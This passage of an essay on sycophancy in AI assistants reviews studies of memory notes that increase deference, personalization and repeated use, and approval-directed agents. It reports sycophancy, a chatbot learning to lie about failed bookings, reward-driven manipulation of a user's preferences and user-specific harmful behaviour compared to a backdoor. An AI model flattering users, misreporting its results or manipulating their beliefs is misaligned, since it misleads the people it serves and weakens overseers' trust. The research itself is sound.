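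Llama became 25% more agreeable when it had the students' full conversations, and 15% more agreeable with invented conversations that revealed nothing about them. So part of the effect can come from having any earlier conversation in the context. The content of that conversation may matter more than its length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites 80,433 trials by Prasad on six models, in which length had a reliable effect only on the smaller models. Whether the earlier messages leaned towards agreement or correction had a much larger effect.

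In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied how memory systems contribute. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a multiple-choice question about the same subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the answer implied by the user's mistake. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

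| What the model had in its context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did more harm than the conversations they summarized because they tended to record the user's belief and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the moral results, averaged over several models, were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake or challenged it. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user's belief was correct, the notes turned 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers to the moral questions into right ones.

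An assistant isn't always wrong to defer to a user on a moral question, but people strongly agreed on the answers to these dilemmas. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced the problem by including the assistant's replies when writing notes, or by summarizing the whole conversation instead of extracting separate facts about the user.

Two other tests link memory to deference. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made replies more deferential for users with very different backgrounds. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models stored beliefs and then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on about 97% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These figures greatly overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that provoked failures and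 counted a question as failed if even one of three replies was bad. But turning memory off substantially reduced the failures.

### Personalization and repeated use

If personalization made people attached to an assistant or too ready to trust it, their approval would become a worse guide to its quality. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested for such effects at Google DeepMind. Each of 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

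- In the *control* condition, the chatbot knew nothing about the person and kept nothing between sessions.
- In the *memory* condition, it received a summary of the earlier sessions.
- In the *survey* condition, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

People in the memory and survey conditions noticed that the chatbot was adapting to them. But in all three conditions, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful with each session, and these ratings rose about as fast without personalization as with it. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. Since everyone used a chatbot, growing familiarity with the study itself could also explain part of the rise. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern: over three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by chatbots that remembered nothing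 between conversations.

Personalization had some effect. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory condition, although they didn't report more intimate conversations. In a separate final task, the memory group accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones.

After the first session, people with either personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. That can't fully explain the memory group's reaction, because their chatbot had no memories yet. The chatbot's extra instructions about how to personalize may have put people off.

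By the end, people in the control and memory conditions had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey condition had not. So the kind of personalization mattered, and having none was not always safer.

The study is good evidence against assuming that personalization quickly creates attachment. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant trained on approval, because the chatbots adapted only through their context and were never trained on anyone's ratings. The study also didn't measure sycophancy.

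### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

Even an assistant that had seen everything the office worker ever did couldn't work out what they wanted without making some assumption about their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any errors. The person's behaviour $\pi$ is then

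$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and must infer both $p$ and $R$. Suppose the worker always approves curt letters to clients. Each row of the table fits this behaviour perfectly.

| What the worker wants | How the worker chooses |
|---|---|
| Curt letters | Picks what they want |
| Courteous letters | Picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Approves curt letters regardless |

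The last row contains the core of the proof. If a planner produces the same behaviour regardless of what the person wants, observing that behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they show that this doesn't help. Explanations like the three in the table are about as simple as any that fit. Any explanation also has a mirror image. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then

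$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account of what humans want and the errors they make would be more complex than the absurd accounts.

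Yet people understand one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An assistant with suitable assumptions could learn the rest from data.

Those assumptions can change what an assistant concludes from the same evidence. In the earlier greeting example, the probability that the user wanted no greeting fell from 50% to 30% when the user left one in. That calculation assumed that users who want no greeting still leave one in 40% of the time. If the assistant had assumed 90%, the probability would have fallen only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49%.

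Asking the user helps, but the answer is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret, so it must assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is safe for questions about greetings but less safe when someone says they want honest criticism.

### Preferences the assistant can change

A different problem arises if the assistant's actions change what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would score this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at +100.

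If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Scoring by Bob's preferences at a different time only replaces this problem with another.

| Preferences used to score the actions | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
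| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Bob's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but chooses clickbait in another example |
| All the preferences Bob might have, each with a veto | Does nothing |
| Those a designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |

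Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which of a person's preferences an AI should follow when those preferences change. They found that each rule either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. Existing methods already use some of these rules implicitly. TAMER relies on the trainer's preferences at each moment, while standard RLHF comes close to relying on the person's final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after reading it.

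Influence isn't always bad. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit an office worker who hates a new filing system for a day and then finds it indispensable. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate. An assistant that keeps drafting short emails may gradually lead the worker to prefer them, and the worker's approval will then seem to confirm that the assistant was right all along.

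### Approval-directed agents

One proposed remedy is to have the assistant choose actions the user would approve of, without trying to increase the approval it gets later. Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip study, describes this in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest estimate.

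Suppose a flattering draft would improve the office worker's mood enough to raise all their ratings by 0.2, but in any given mood they would rate an honest draft 0.1 higher than the flattering one. A system that maximizes the ratings it receives would write the flattering draft, because that draft would end up with a rating 0.1 higher. An approval-directed agent compares how the worker would rate the two drafts in the same mood, so it writes the honest one.

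Christiano also expects this design to fail less badly than one that pursues a fixed goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes half-hearted but doesn't work against the overseer. However, the agent takes only actions whose merits the overseer can recognize. A chess program would choose moves that looked good to its overseer, even if it could have found better ones.

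*MONA* (2025) turns a similar idea into a training method. It rewards each action for its immediate result plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count towards an action, so training doesn't favour long plans that the overseer can't follow.

Having the model look only one step ahead wouldn't have prevented the worst results in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The conversations about personal problems and politics lasted a single exchange, and the model still learned to say whatever pleased the user. To protect against immediate flattery, the overseer has to think for longer before approving a response.

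That kind of judgement is harder to collect. An assistant could show the office worker five old drafts a week, together with the clients' replies, and ask for new ratings. Over 50 working weeks, this would give 250 considered judgements, compared with about 5,000 quick corrections. The assistant would have to use the smaller set to learn when the worker's first reaction was misleading. Rewarding the assistant for these later ratings could also give it a new incentive to influence the worker before they make them.

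*Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues, more optimistically, that an assistant doesn't need to understand its user perfectly. An assistant with a roughly correct understanding would still know to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate them, and the user could then correct the remaining errors. The FAQ also raises the main objection, that training may only teach the assistant to appear to do what the user wants, which is what the simulated booking chatbot learned.

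### Principles the user can't train away

Developers can also fix some principles in advance, so that user approval can't change them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes honesty as a principle. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned more safeguards for honesty.

Williams and colleagues tested how well such safeguards work during training. They used another model to discard conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In one version, that model checked the conversations against written principles. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking test, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about its success, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead. The researchers also added standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did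 little to reduce harm in conversations about personal problems, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

Pulipaka and colleagues applied principles through prompts while the model was in use. The prompt that best balanced the risks and benefits of memory instructed models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. A cruder method was to supply only the memories most similar to the question. The strictest version reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%, so the assistant was barely personalised. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires.

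The office worker has a strong claim to decide how their own emails sound. If they want blunt emails despite understanding that these may drive clients away, an assistant that secretly softened the emails would be overriding their choice. The claim is much weaker when other people are harmed, as when the worker rewards the assistant for deceiving clients or spreading lies about a colleague.

Users can train a model to behave harmfully without meaning to. Williams and colleagues compare a model that behaves harmfully only with a particular user to one with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a specific cue triggers. Developers who test the model with other users' profiles could easily miss the harmful behaviour. Since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, developers shouldn't rely for safety only on weights that the user's feedback can change. They could have a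 separate, fixed model check consequential actions before the assistant takes them.

Some limits also protect the user's authority. A traveller can't decide what to do about a failed booking if the assistant hides the failure, so an assistant should report its errors even if its user has always reacted badly to hearing about them. Approval also shouldn't determine what the assistant takes to be true. The worker can choose how gently the assistant tells them that a contract is a bad deal, but not whether the assistant considers it one.

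The right response is harder to determine when a user's wishes conflict over time. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Respecting her authority could mean following either instruction. The assistant could ask Alice in advance how to handle a change of mind, perhaps by waiting a day before acting on it, but she may later object to that arrangement too.

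Someone also has to choose the fixed principles, which is a value judgement, like choosing which of Bob's preferences is correct. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users from every culture. That is a good reason to leave style to the user and keep the list of fixed principles short. A company that writes the list has a commercial interest in its users' approval, so users and outside experts need to be able to read and challenge it.
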